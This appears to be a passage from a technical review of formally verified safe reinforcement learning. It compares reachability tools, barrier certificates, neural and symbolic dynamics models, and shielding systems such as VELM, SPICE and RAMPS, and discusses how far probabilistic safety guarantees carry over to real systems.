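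Most learned equation models predict the next state directly, so the tool can skip this integration and just substitute one Taylor model into the formula to get the next. Wang and Zhu used Flow* this way, adding an interval from −ε to ε at every step to cover the model's error bound.

The size of the polynomials becomes a problem in larger systems. A polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients with the cart-pole's four variables and 1,820 with a quadrotor's twelve. Shen and Chou keep mainly the linear terms and move the rest into the remainder, so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. Their tool, DiffReach, computed bounds for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. The bounds were looser for a ten-joint arm. The computed horizontal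 range of its tip was 0.84 wide, compared with 0.48 in simulation, and splitting the starting set into 512 parts only reduced it to 0.74.

### Barrier certificates and solvers

Reachability analysis proves safety for a fixed number of steps. A barrier certificate can prove it for all time. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every allowed start.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
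3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for the next state s′.

A rollout that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) calls the set of states with B(s) ≤ 0 an inductive invariant, meaning that it contains all the starting states and no unsafe states, and that no step can leave it. Checking this requires only one step of the model, so no error builds up over time.

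Finding B is the hard part. When the model and controller are polynomials, a program can search for a polynomial B by treating its coefficients as unknowns. Each condition then requires some polynomial never to be negative on a given set. This is hard to check directly, but a sum of squares is never negative, and optimisers can search for sums of squares efficiently. For example, 0.25 − (x − x²) equals (x − 0.5)², so x − x² never exceeds 0.25.

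SINDy models with a polynomial library, such as Zolman and colleagues' quadratic swing-up model, suit this method, though the controller would have to be a polynomial too. The search grows quickly with the number of variables. With a quadratic model and a B of degree 4, B(s′) has degree 8, and so up to 495 coefficients for four variables and 125,970 for twelve. The method cannot handle sines unless the user replaces them with polynomials and accounts for the error. Wang and Zhu chose reachability analysis over barrier certificates because the certificates have difficulty with non-polynomial dynamics.

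Solvers such as dReal can handle sines and exponentials. The user asks for a counterexample, for instance a state with B(s) ≤ 0 whose next state has B(s′) > 0. The solver divides the state space into boxes, discards every box in which interval bounds rule out a counterexample, and splits the others. If no boxes are left, the third property holds. Otherwise, dReal returns a small box that satisfies the conditions to within a tolerance the user chooses.

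The function x − x² shows why the tolerance is necessary. Plain intervals can prove that the function stays below 0.26 if the pieces near x = 0.5 are 0.01 wide. They can't prove that it never exceeds 0.25, however small the pieces are, because the upper bound for the piece that starts at 0.5 is always slightly above 0.25. As with any method that splits boxes, the time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

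The form of the learned formula largely determines which method is practical:

| The formula contains | Example | Practical methods |
|---|---|---|
| only sums and products, with few variables | SINDy with a quadratic library | barrier certificates by polynomial optimisation |
| sines, cosines or exponentials | Wang and Zhu's cart-pole model | Taylor models, dReal |
| quotients | the true cart-pole law | Taylor models or dReal, if the denominators stay away from zero |
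| jumps or caps | the term with sign(ω) in Derner and colleagues' pendulum model | any of these, after splitting into cases |

The 2026 competition also had a category for nonlinear equations. In a separate *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) applied six tools to seven problems. Among these tools, CORA and JuliaReach compute reachable sets, PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover.

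### Formulas that are hard to verify

A learned formula can be accurate and still give a verification tool trouble. Kamienny and Lamprier's equation for the pole's angular velocity contains the product

(−0.031ω − 2.014) · (0.016ω − cos(1.053θ))

The product stays between 2.006 and 2.015 for an upright pole and angular velocities between −3 and 3 radians per second, because the two terms with ω nearly cancel. Interval arithmetic on the equation as written gives 1.83 to 2.21, a range about 40 times as wide. Expanding the brackets before the analysis would remove most of this error and also make the equation easier for people to read.

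The equation for the angle has a singularity at an angular velocity ω near 45 radians per second. If a loose over-approximation of ω includes it, the bound on the next angle becomes infinite and the proof fails, even if no rollout comes close to that speed. Friction terms and caps on torque cause a milder problem. A model with one cap has three cases (below, within and above the limits), and the verifier has to split a set that straddles a limit or bound it more loosely.

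### Why networks are harder

Most networks that verification tools handle consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If z stays on one side of zero for the whole set of inputs being checked, the unit is linear on that set and causes no error. Otherwise, an exact analysis has to consider both cases, and each such unit can double the total number of cases.

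A small neural model with 400 ReLU units has 20,000 units when unrolled for 50 steps. A verifier may have to split each unit into two cases, one for each side of zero, which gives up to 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. In practice, many units stay on one side of zero, especially when the starting set is small, so there are fewer splits. Wang and Zhu's cart-pole formulas involve only 550 nonlinear operations over the same 50 steps.

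Sasaki and colleagues note that exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Formulas have no advantage in theory, because when they contain sines and unbounded variables, no algorithm can decide every question about them. Equation models are easier to verify in practice because they are smaller.

Large networks need approximate methods. The best known is CROWN, which bounds a whole network f between two linear functions of its input:

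W₁x + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂ for every x in a given box

Bounding each ReLU unit between two parallel lines is fast enough for large networks, but it adds some slack for every unit whose input range straddles zero. For example, a network can copy its input exactly with two units, as x′ = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, the tightest parallel bounds on max(0, x) are x/2 and x/2 + 0.5, and those on max(0, −x) are −x/2 and −x/2 + 0.5. Subtracting them puts x′ between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, which widens the range from [−1, 1] to [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 times as wide as the original.

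DiffReach uses bands with parallel edges because they have the same form as a linear Taylor model. Other bounds, or a model that predicts only the change in x, would avoid the error in this small example. But similar slack appears throughout a deep network, and methods that use little compute cannot remove it everywhere, whereas the formula x′ = x has no slack.

Wang and Zhu's main argument for learning equations is that over-approximation errors accumulate when a tool applies a neural network repeatedly, while formulas suit analysis over a whole task. They cite earlier work for the claim about errors. Their own experiments compare complete agents, so they do not measure how much tighter the bounds on an equation model are.

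### What tools for networks can do now

In 2024, Wu and colleagues repeatedly verified a neural controller and a neural dynamics model inside a learning loop, which Anderson and colleagues had described in 2020 as computationally infeasible for networks. Wu and colleagues' environments follow known equations, which they approximated with ReLU networks so that a single tool, α,β-CROWN, could bound the model and the controller together.

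One method trains the controller to be provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. Each stage adds a penalty for any computed set that touches an unsafe region. The method also records starting regions that came close to failing, so that progress on later steps does not undo the proof for earlier ones. To save memory, it uses the bounds from one block of steps as the starting set for the next. If some starts still fail, it trains an additional controller for them.

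| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe, best existing method | Steps proved safe, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 13 | 50 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 4 | 15 |

The existing methods did not train for provable safety, so their numbers are low partly because their controllers were not always safe. Wu and colleagues' controllers had no failures in 10 million simulated episodes of 500 steps per task, but the proofs cover only the first 15 to 80 steps. On lane following, the proof also came with a lower reward, 214 compared with 320 to 383 for the other methods. Rewards were similar on the other tasks.

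Later work has extended this approach. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses the same gradual increase in steps for image-based controllers. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) computes reachable sets with CROWN during training and adjusts the controller to shrink or move them. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adds a statistical margin for error in a learned neural model, so its guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

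Shen and Chou apply the idea to the dynamics model itself. They train the network to predict while also penalising the total width of its reachable sets. The resulting models predicted only slightly worse than ordinary ones, and their reachable sets were much tighter. In a speed test on a network with three layers of 96 units, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than an existing CROWN implementation, with only slightly looser bounds.

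One of their results goes against the usual ranking, in which equations are easier to verify. Over horizons up to five times longer than in their main quadrotor tests, the sets for the neural dynamics model stayed relatively stable. A neural controller acting on the quadrotor's differential equations produced infinite sets in 42% of runs, or 24% after splitting. The comparison is uneven, because the neural model followed a fixed list of actions, while the equations had a neural controller in the loop and had to be integrated in continuous time. An equation model that predicts the next state directly would avoid the integration. Still, the result shows that a network trained for verification can be easier to analyse than equations that are integrated in continuous time with a neural controller.

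### Guarantees that avoid analysing the network exactly

Some methods give up a strict proof about the neural model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) check an agent's proposed action with an ensemble of networks like the one in PETS. Each network predicts an average path and an ellipsoid of uncertainty around it. To move the ellipsoid forward one step, the method replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, applies a feedback controller that pulls the system back towards the path, and adds the network's uncertainty. An action passes only if every network's ellipsoids stay within the safe region along the whole path and end where a known backup controller can keep the system safe.

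This method substantially reduced safety violations compared with other safe-learning methods, and eliminated them when the agent also had a rough model of the physics. However, it is not a proof in the sense used here, because the linear approximation ignores higher-order terms without bounding them. The guarantee also assumes that the ensemble captures the real system's behaviour, which Gronauer and colleagues themselves call a very strong assumption.

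In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) compute reachable sets from recorded trajectories, without verifying a learned model. They represent the sets as zonotopes, which are boxes after a linear transformation, so rotating a zonotope does not enlarge it. The agent still uses an ensemble of networks to propose plans, but the safety check relies only on the data. The check needs an upper bound on how fast the system's response can change between nearby states and actions. The number of samples needed to estimate this bound grows steeply with the number of variables. A grid with ten values for each of the cart-pole's four state variables and its push would need 100,000 samples. The method also assumes that the robot can always brake to a stop, which a balancing pole cannot do.

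### Neural controllers

Agents usually learn a neural controller even when their dynamics model is a formula, so a proof has to cover both. According to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), nonlinear dynamics make the analysis harder because errors from both the network and the equations have to be controlled. To address this, FABRIC combines forward analysis from the initial states with backward analysis. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods that combined networks with tools such as Flow* often had large over-approximation errors.

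The category that Sasaki and colleagues report on tests this combination of known equations and neural controllers. Four tools attempted 12 problems and solved essentially the same set as in 2025. Although the networks were small, with at most 1,000 neurons, the cart-pole was too hard for most of the tools. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and has to bring the pole to rest within eight seconds and keep it there for two more, which takes 500 passes through the network. CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank every side of the box of starting states to 40% of its length, leaving less than 3% of the volume.

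A spacecraft docking problem remained unsolved even though its equations are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety condition, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on the distance to the target. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft stays within this limit only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

How the controller was trained can affect the difficulty of verification as much as the equations do. In a navigation task, two networks of the same size steered the same simulated robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single points. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, a competing tool, took almost an hour and had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts.

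Wang and Zhu avoid the problem by approximating the neural controller with a linear one whose coefficients change at every time step. They verify this linear controller, rather than the neural one, together with the learned equations. A linear controller adds no ReLU units to split.

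## How can an agent use verified equations to explore safely?

The linear controller that Wang and Zhu verify is part of VELM, a system that tries to keep an agent safe while it learns. This is harder than proving a finished controller safe, because a learning agent keeps changing its policy and has to try unfamiliar actions to improve.

Training produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_T. In safe exploration, the last policy should maximize return, and every policy after π₀ should keep the probability of entering unsafe states below a chosen limit. π₀ is exempt because the agent starts without data and so has no model for checking its actions.

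A common solution is a shield, which replaces any proposed action that it cannot show to be safe. REVEL, a 2020 system by Anderson and colleagues, updates a verified shield during training. A neural network proposes an action, and the shield uses formulas to bound every state that could follow. If all of these states lie in an inductive invariant of a simple, piecewise linear controller (a set of safe states that the controller never leaves once inside), the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. REVEL protects even the first policy, but the user has to supply worst-case formulas for the environment and build the first safe controller by hand.

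Writing such a model is still a burden. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects a shield generator to Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, and reports that the environment model is the only thing users still have to specify. VELM learns its model from data instead.

### How VELM builds its shield

VELM first runs a random neural policy in the real environment without protection and records the transitions. Operon then fits the formulas to them. This step produced the first of the two cart-pole models discussed earlier.

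The error interval that VELM adds to each prediction is wide enough to cover every transition recorded so far:

F(s, a) = f(s, a) + [−ε, ε]

For a motionless, upright pole and a full push to the right, the learned formula predicts an angular velocity of −0.293 radians per second. If the error bound ε were 0.001, the model would include every velocity from −0.294 to −0.292. In simulated rollouts, VELM picks a velocity at random from this range, and SAC trains the neural policy on the results. For verification, VELM considers every velocity in the range.

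The linear controller that VELM verifies in place of the neural policy chooses its action at step t by

a = k(t) · s + b(t)

For the cart-pole, k(t) has four numbers and b(t) has one, so a controller for 200 steps has 1,000 parameters. The function for each step only has to match the network on the states the system can be in at that step.

A close copy of the network may still be unsafe, so VELM adjusts the controller to minimise

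D + λV

D is the mean squared difference between the controller's actions and the network's. V measures how far the reachable sets extend into the unsafe region. If the pole must stay within 0.2 radians and Flow*, the reachability tool, computes a range that extends to 0.23 at the worst step, V is 0.03. After each adjustment, λ increases by an amount proportional to V, so safety gets more weight the longer the controller fails. VELM stops when D has stopped improving and V is zero, which means Flow* has proved the controller safe in the model.

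Flow* does not provide the derivatives of V, so VELM estimates them by trial. It changes all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and runs Flow* on both versions. The difference in V shows which direction is safer. This takes many Flow* runs, which is practical only because both the model and the controller are simple. The published algorithm has no rule for stopping if it never finds a safe controller, which could happen if ε is large or the starting states are too close to danger.

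### The shield in operation

The verified controller has one reachable set for each step, S₀, S₁, …, S_H, where H is the length of the task. At step t, the neural network proposes an action, and the shield computes the box of next states that the model allows. If the whole box fits inside one of the sets from S₀ to S_{t+1}, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the shield finds the latest set Sᵢ that contains the current state and uses the linear controller's action for step i. In the model, that action always leads into Sᵢ₊₁. Step i must be no later than t, or the agent could run out of sets before the episode ends. The pseudocode omits this condition, although the safety proof relies on it.

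The agent can visit the sets in a different order from the linear controller, or stay near the start for a while, but it cannot leave the region that the linear controller can reach. If that controller only pushes gently, its sets may all exclude an angular velocity of −0.293. The shield will then block a full push from rest, even if the agent could recover from it.

Wang and Zhu illustrate the shield with adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another closely without hitting it. Without the shield, their neural policy brakes too late and crashes. The shield sometimes intervenes long before the cars are close, because braking can't prevent a collision that is only a few steps away.

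After each round of exploration, VELM compares the new transitions with the model's predictions. It reruns Operon only if a real next state fell outside the predicted interval, which saves a lot of time, but it rebuilds the shield every round because the neural policy has changed. A new shield can disrupt learning. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses learned models with discrete states, the first model update typically produced a very different shield, so the agent in effect faced a new environment. Its reward recovered as the policy adapted.

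VELM's proof covers a fixed number of steps, whereas REVEL's invariant has no time limit. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) lists covering only a limited number of steps as a general weakness of shields that use reachability analysis, along with the extra computing time that tighter bounds require. It proposes deriving shields from controllers that a person has proved safe with an interactive theorem prover, which requires more human work.

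### SPICE

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduced SPICE, the main system that Wang and Zhu compare with VELM. VELM computes forwards from the starting states, while SPICE works backwards from the safety condition using weakest preconditions. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a function's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a function adds 1 to its input, the weakest precondition for a positive output is that the input is greater than −1.

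In the paper's main example, a car has to stay at or below a speed of 1. Its speed v changes with the acceleration a and an unknown error e between −0.01 and 0.01:

v′ = v + 0.1a + e

The car's speed is 0.9, and SPICE looks two steps ahead. It substitutes this equation into the conditions v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1, and assumes the worst error each time. The result is two conditions on the accelerations a₀ and a₁:

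0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

The first condition limits a₀ to 0.9, and the second limits the sum of the two accelerations to 0.8. Suppose the agent proposes a₀ = 1. SPICE finds the closest value of a₀ that some a₁ can follow safely, which the paper gives as 0.8. This assumes the car cannot brake. If it could, accelerating by 0.9 and then by −0.1 would satisfy both conditions.

The model is nonlinear in most environments, so SPICE replaces it with a linear approximation around the current state and the proposed action, plus an error margin. A solver then finds the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies all the conditions. SPICE repeats this at every step, whereas VELM only evaluates its formulas and checks whether a box fits inside a set.

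SPICE looks five steps ahead by default. With a horizon of one step, the agent easily ends up in states where every action is unsafe. Very long horizons also increased violations on several tasks, because error margins add up until no sequence of actions passes the check. SPICE then uses a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the system safe.

Wang and Zhu attribute SPICE's short horizon to its linear approximation. Another likely reason is that SPICE plans a fixed sequence of actions, while VELM's linear controller reacts to the state. The simplified pole equations from the discussion of interval arithmetic illustrate the difference. With an error of up to ε per step in both the angle and the angular velocity, a fixed sequence of pushes leaves the predicted angle uncertain by up to 5.3ε after five steps and about 360ε after 50. If the controller pushes with F = 20θ + 5ω instead,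 the uncertainty never exceeds 31ε, because the controller corrects each error as it appears.

### VELM's results

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks with five seeds each. VELM's policies, apart from the first, unprotected one, had almost no safety violations during training. Overall, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It also had fewer unsafe steps than MBPPO-Lagrangian on every task. MBPPO-Lagrangian learns a neural model and penalises the policy for predicted violations, but has no shield.

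The table shows how often each shield replaced the agent's action, and the share of VELM's running time that went into building its shield.

| Task | Interventions, VELM | Interventions, SPICE | Time spent on VELM's shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% | 8% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 23% | 78% | 5% |
| Obstacle beside the path | 11% | 70% | 5% |
| Obstacle in the path | 26% | 34% | 38% |
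| Driving with a speed limit | 3% | 18% | 6% |
| Loop around an obstacle | 17% | 44% | 23% |
| Cart-pole | 12% | 81% | 23% |
| Cart-pole, rewarded for moving sideways | 16% | 55% | 55% |
| Cart-pole, rewarded for leaning | 1% | 78% | 3% |
| LALO20 (molecular network) | 49% | 79% | 70% |

On the cart-pole, SPICE intervened far more often than VELM and still had more violations. Wang and Zhu explain that a poor linear approximation can block safe actions and let unsafe ones through. The pendulum may be an example of the second problem, since SPICE almost never intervened there.

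The two cart-pole variants with unusual rewards are a harder test, because the best policy has to come close to the safety limit. In one, the reward is the square of the cart's position, and the cart must stay within 0.9 units of the centre. On both variants, VELM earned about as much reward as plain SAC, which ignores safety.

LALO20 was the only task on which VELM earned noticeably less reward than SAC. It has seven state variables, and its starting states lie close to the unsafe region, so the shield replaced almost half of the actions. Frequent interventions slow learning. As Anderson and colleagues explained for REVEL, an action chosen by the shield does not depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from it. SPICE also had almost no violations on LALO20, but it intervened even more often and earned little reward.

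Across all ten tasks, fitting the equations took about 9% of VELM's running time and building the shield about 28%. Training the neural policy took most of the rest, and no task needed more than 20 minutes in total. Most of the fitting time went to adaptive cruise control, which took 490 seconds, while no other task took more than 48. Its lead car accelerates at random, so new transitions may often have fallen outside the predicted interval and triggered another search.

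### What the comparison leaves open

In the original SPICE paper, Anderson and colleagues describe the dynamics model as a piecewise linear function, which they fit with the library PyEarth. Wang and Zhu instead write that SPICE, like MBPPO-Lagrangian, learns the dynamics with neural networks. Unless Wang and Zhu changed SPICE's model, which they do not mention, their main comparison is between two kinds of explicit formula, each with its own method of analysis. VELM's advantage over SPICE is therefore not evidence that equations are safer than neural models.

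MBPPO-Lagrangian, one of the baselines, uses a neural model but has no shield. No baseline combines a neural model with VELM's linear controller, reachable sets and shield, so the experiments do not isolate the benefit of the equations. Such a baseline was hard to build with Flow*, but the verification tools that Wu and colleagues applied to neural dynamics models might now make it possible on small tasks.

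The percentage reduction also depends on how well SPICE performed. In their own experiments, Anderson and colleagues counted 1,169 violations for SPICE on the loop around an obstacle. A group that includes SPICE's first author later found none on a task with the same name. The two evaluations used different training lengths and penalties, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the difference shows how sensitive violation counts are to the setup.

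The most serious practical limitation is that the first policy runs without protection. A real robot may be damaged in its first few random episodes. SPICE has the same problem, and Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious model and refining it. An engineer could also collect the first transitions with a slow, hand-built controller. Equation models have an advantage if they need only a few dozen transitions, because the unprotected phase can then be short. But slow movements produce data from a narrow range, with the risks described earlier for the pendulum.

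All ten tasks are simulated and small, with at most seven state variables (in LALO20). Larger systems make every step of VELM harder because Operon has to find more formulas, the polynomials in Flow* grow quickly, and the linear controller has more parameters to adjust.

### Later systems

Two systems from 2026 handle larger robots, but they replace symbolic regression with linear models. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, introduced RAMPS, which learns a model of the form

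z′ = Az + Ba + c

In the simple version, z is the state itself. In the Koopman version, z also contains features computed by a neural network, which is trained so that the enlarged state changes almost linearly. The equation is explicit in both versions, but it is hard to interpret when most of its variables are learned features.

RAMPS checks safety up to five steps ahead and leaves a margin that grows with the accumulated model error. On many mechanical systems, it needs to look at least two steps ahead because forces act with a delay. In the cart-pole, for example, the next angle is θ + 0.02ω, which does not depend on the push, so a shield that checks only the next angle may detect a problem too late to prevent it. At every step, RAMPS uses the longest horizon for which it can find a safe sequence of actions. This takes less than half a millisecond on average.

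The largest task is a simulated humanoid with 348 state variables. Ambadkar and colleagues also tried VELM on the walking and running robots, but it did not train stably and had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The table below gives the average number of violations during training for the other methods. The first row gives the lowest result on each task among three methods that penalise violations but have no shield. "Failed" means that training stopped or the agent never completed a safe episode.

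| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without a shield | 91 | 620 | 122 | 1,221 | 172 |
| SPICE, linear model | 495 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| SPICE, Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | failed | failed |
| RAMPS, linear model, PPO | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC | 25 | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

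These experiments include the kind of swap that VELM's lack. Replacing only SPICE's model with the Koopman model reduced violations on the pendulum from 495 to 87. Also replacing SPICE's shield with RAMPS's reduced them to 53. On the cheetah, the linear version of RAMPS had the fewest violations but earned less reward than the Koopman version. The linear version's model is less accurate, so it needs larger margins and changes the agent's actions more. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the margin for model error, violations continued throughout training, whatever the other settings.

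The same group also built SPARKD, which applies SPICE's backward calculation to a Koopman model. *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues) reports that on the pendulum, the model explained 98% of the variance one step ahead, 89% after five steps and only 37% after 50, so the group chose a horizon of five steps. SPARKD requires only the next step to be provably safe, and allows later steps of the plan to break the limits at a high penalty. This avoids unnecessary use of a backup controller, but the agent may enter a state from which it cannot escape. On the hopper, SPARKD had 161 violations, against at least 620 for the methods without a shield.

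VELM aims to check the whole task in advance, but RAMPS and SPARKD do not. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shares VELM's aim, but it uses the environment's known equations instead of learning the dynamics. It verifies decision-tree policies. When the verifier finds a reachable set that crosses the safety limit, VESPA traces it back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. On the cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe from 64 to at least 93. On Mountain Car with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof that the policy would reach the goal within 200 steps.

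None of the cart-pole policies with nearly maximal return passed verification for the full 200 steps, and the verifier could prove one of them safe for only 27 steps. Some of these policies may still be safe, because König and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which gives loose bounds. VESPA's training method would be dangerous on a real machine, since it deliberately starts episodes in states that may lead to failure. An agent with a learned equation model could run those episodes in the model instead.

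## What does a proof about a learned model say about the real system?

A proof that a policy is safe in a learned model carries over to the real system only if every real next state lies within the model's error bound. VELM's proof covers every rollout that stays inside the boxes of next states its model predicts, so it covers the real system's rollouts if they always stay inside those boxes too. If the real system steps outside a box even once, the proof no longer applies, although the agent may still be safe.

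Wang and Zhu prove by induction that their shield keeps the agent safe for the whole episode. The agent starts in a verified set, and no verified set contains an unsafe state. From any state in a verified set, the shield allows only actions whose predicted box lies in a verified set. The real next state lies in the box, so it is in a verified set too.

### The probability theorem

Real environments are often random, so Wang and Zhu also allow for occasional misses. Let d be an upper limit on the probability that the real next state falls outside the predicted box, whatever the current state and action. The agent then stays safe for t steps with probability at least

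(1 − d)^t

Even a small d weakens the guarantee over an episode. With d = 0.001 and 200 steps, the guaranteed probability is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The true probability may be higher, because many misses are harmless.

To keep the probability of failure over H steps at or below δ, (1 − d)^H must be at least 1 − δ, which gives

d ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H)

For 99% safety over 200 steps, d can be at most about 0.00005. The condition printed in the VELM paper is different:

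d < 1 − (1 − δ)/e^H

The printed condition is wrong. For a single step and δ = 0.01, d should be at most 0.01, but the condition allows values up to 0.64, for which the theorem guarantees only a 36% probability of safety. For 200 steps, the condition allows almost any d below 1. The earlier SPICE paper by Anderson and colleagues has a theorem of the same form and nearly the same faulty condition, with H − 1 in place of H, so the mistake probably came from there. The theorem itself does not depend on the condition.

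To use the theorem, an engineer has to show that d is small enough. Suppose the engineer fixes the formula and ε, then tests them on n new, independent transitions and finds no misses. If the miss rate were d, this would happen with probability (1 − d)^n. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/d transitions.

| Guarantee | Steps | Largest allowed d | Transitions needed without a miss |
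|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 200 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 0.0005 | 5,700 |
| 99% | 200 | 0.00005 | 60,000 |
| 99% | 500 | 0.00002 | 150,000 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 0.000005 | 600,000 |

Arora and colleagues fitted their equation models to 20 to 100 transitions. Testing such a model well enough for a 99% guarantee would take hundreds or thousands of times as much data as fitting it. The cart-pole produces 60,000 transitions in 20 minutes, but successive transitions are very similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

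The same amount of data could support the guarantee without a model. If a policy completes 299 independent episodes of 200 steps, also about 60,000 steps in total, without a failure, it is safe in at least 99% of episodes, with 95% confidence. One advantage of testing the model instead is that a miss reveals a problem without necessarily causing a crash. Another is that an error bound that holds throughout a region applies to every later policy that stays there, whereas a test of whole episodes covers only the policy that ran them. VELM changes its policy every round, so it would need new test episodes each time.

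### How VELM estimates the error bound

VELM sets ε to the largest error on the transitions recorded so far. These include the transitions Operon used to fit the formula, so the formula's errors on them tend to be smaller than its errors on new data. In the extreme case, a formula has enough constants to pass through every recorded point, so ε is zero even though the model may be wrong everywhere else.

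Data held out from the search would avoid this problem. If a new transition comes from the same source as n held-out ones, the probability that its error exceeds the largest held-out error is at most 1/(n + 1). Wang and Zhu do not hold out data in this way. They assume that d will be small with enough data, but do not say how much is enough.

A held-out test also gives only an average miss rate over the tested transitions, while the theorem's d must bound the probability of a miss for every state and action. The difference is greatest in deterministic environments such as the cart-pole, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the probability of a miss for each state and action is either 0 or 1. If there is a miss anywhere, d is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

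A weaker version of the theorem uses d, the average miss rate over the steps that a policy takes. The probability of at least one miss in H steps is then at most Hd. For d = 0.001 and 200 steps, the probability of no miss is at least 80%, almost the same guarantee as before. But d now applies only to the policy it was averaged over. Suppose that all misses occur in 1% of the states, where one step in ten is a miss. A policy that visits all states equally has an average miss rate of 0.001, but a policy that spends the whole episode in that 1% has less than a one in a billion chance of completing 200 steps without a miss.

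### When the policy reaches new states

Reinforcement learning causes this kind of change by design, because a better policy visits different states. A formula can fit all the old data and still fail in the new states. For example, the pendulum data from within 0.1 radians of upright could not distinguish 0.75 sin φ from 0.75φ. The error bound estimated from such data could be as small as 0.000125 radians per second, but at 2 radians the wrong formula's error is about 6,500 times that. An action could be proved safe under the wrong formula, with no mathematical errors, and still make the real pendulum hit something.

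Refitting after a miss corrects VELM's model for the next round, but the agent has already taken the step. The shield keeps a new policy within the verified sets, but those sets come from the learned model and may include states the agent has never visited. An engineer could compare the sets with the recorded data and treat any regions the data doesn't cover as untested.

Adding a safety margin to ε reduces misses but makes the proof harder. Under the linear controller used earlier for the simplified pole equations, errors of up to ε per step can shift the angle by 31ε. If the pole must stay within 0.2 radians, an ε of 0.001 uses up 0.031 of that. At an ε of about 0.0065, model error alone uses up the whole limit, so no proof for this controller can succeed.

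VELM had few violations, which suggests that its estimated bounds were good enough on the ten test tasks but does not establish a value of d for any of them. Anderson and colleagues describe SPICE as, strictly speaking, a statistical approach, because nobody can guarantee safety without knowing the environment in advance, and the same is true of VELM.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction is a way to choose an error bound with a known average miss rate. The user sorts the errors on n held-out cases from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

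k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The error on a new case then exceeds this value with probability at most α. The method works for any model, whether equations or a neural network. It assumes that the new and held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from the same source.

For α = 0.00005, the method needs at least 19,999 held-out cases. This is fewer than the 60,000 above because the guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets the user might have drawn. It does not give 95% confidence in the bound from one particular set.

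The steps of a rollout are not exchangeable, since each state depends on the one before. ReCORS, the method introduced in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, therefore calibrates its errors on whole trajectories. It uses a neural model to predict the state after each of K steps and gives every step its own error margin. The simplest way to cover the whole trajectory is to divide α, the allowed probability of a miss, among the steps. With 50 steps and α = 0.1, each step's margin may miss the true state with probability 0.002. ReCORS can also take the largest weighted error in each trajectory and calibrate that single number. In most tests, the two options gave about the same result.

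The method then draws N new starting states and checks whether the predicted states, including their margins, avoid the unsafe region. If this succeeds for V of the N starts, the probability that the policy is safe for K steps is at least

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

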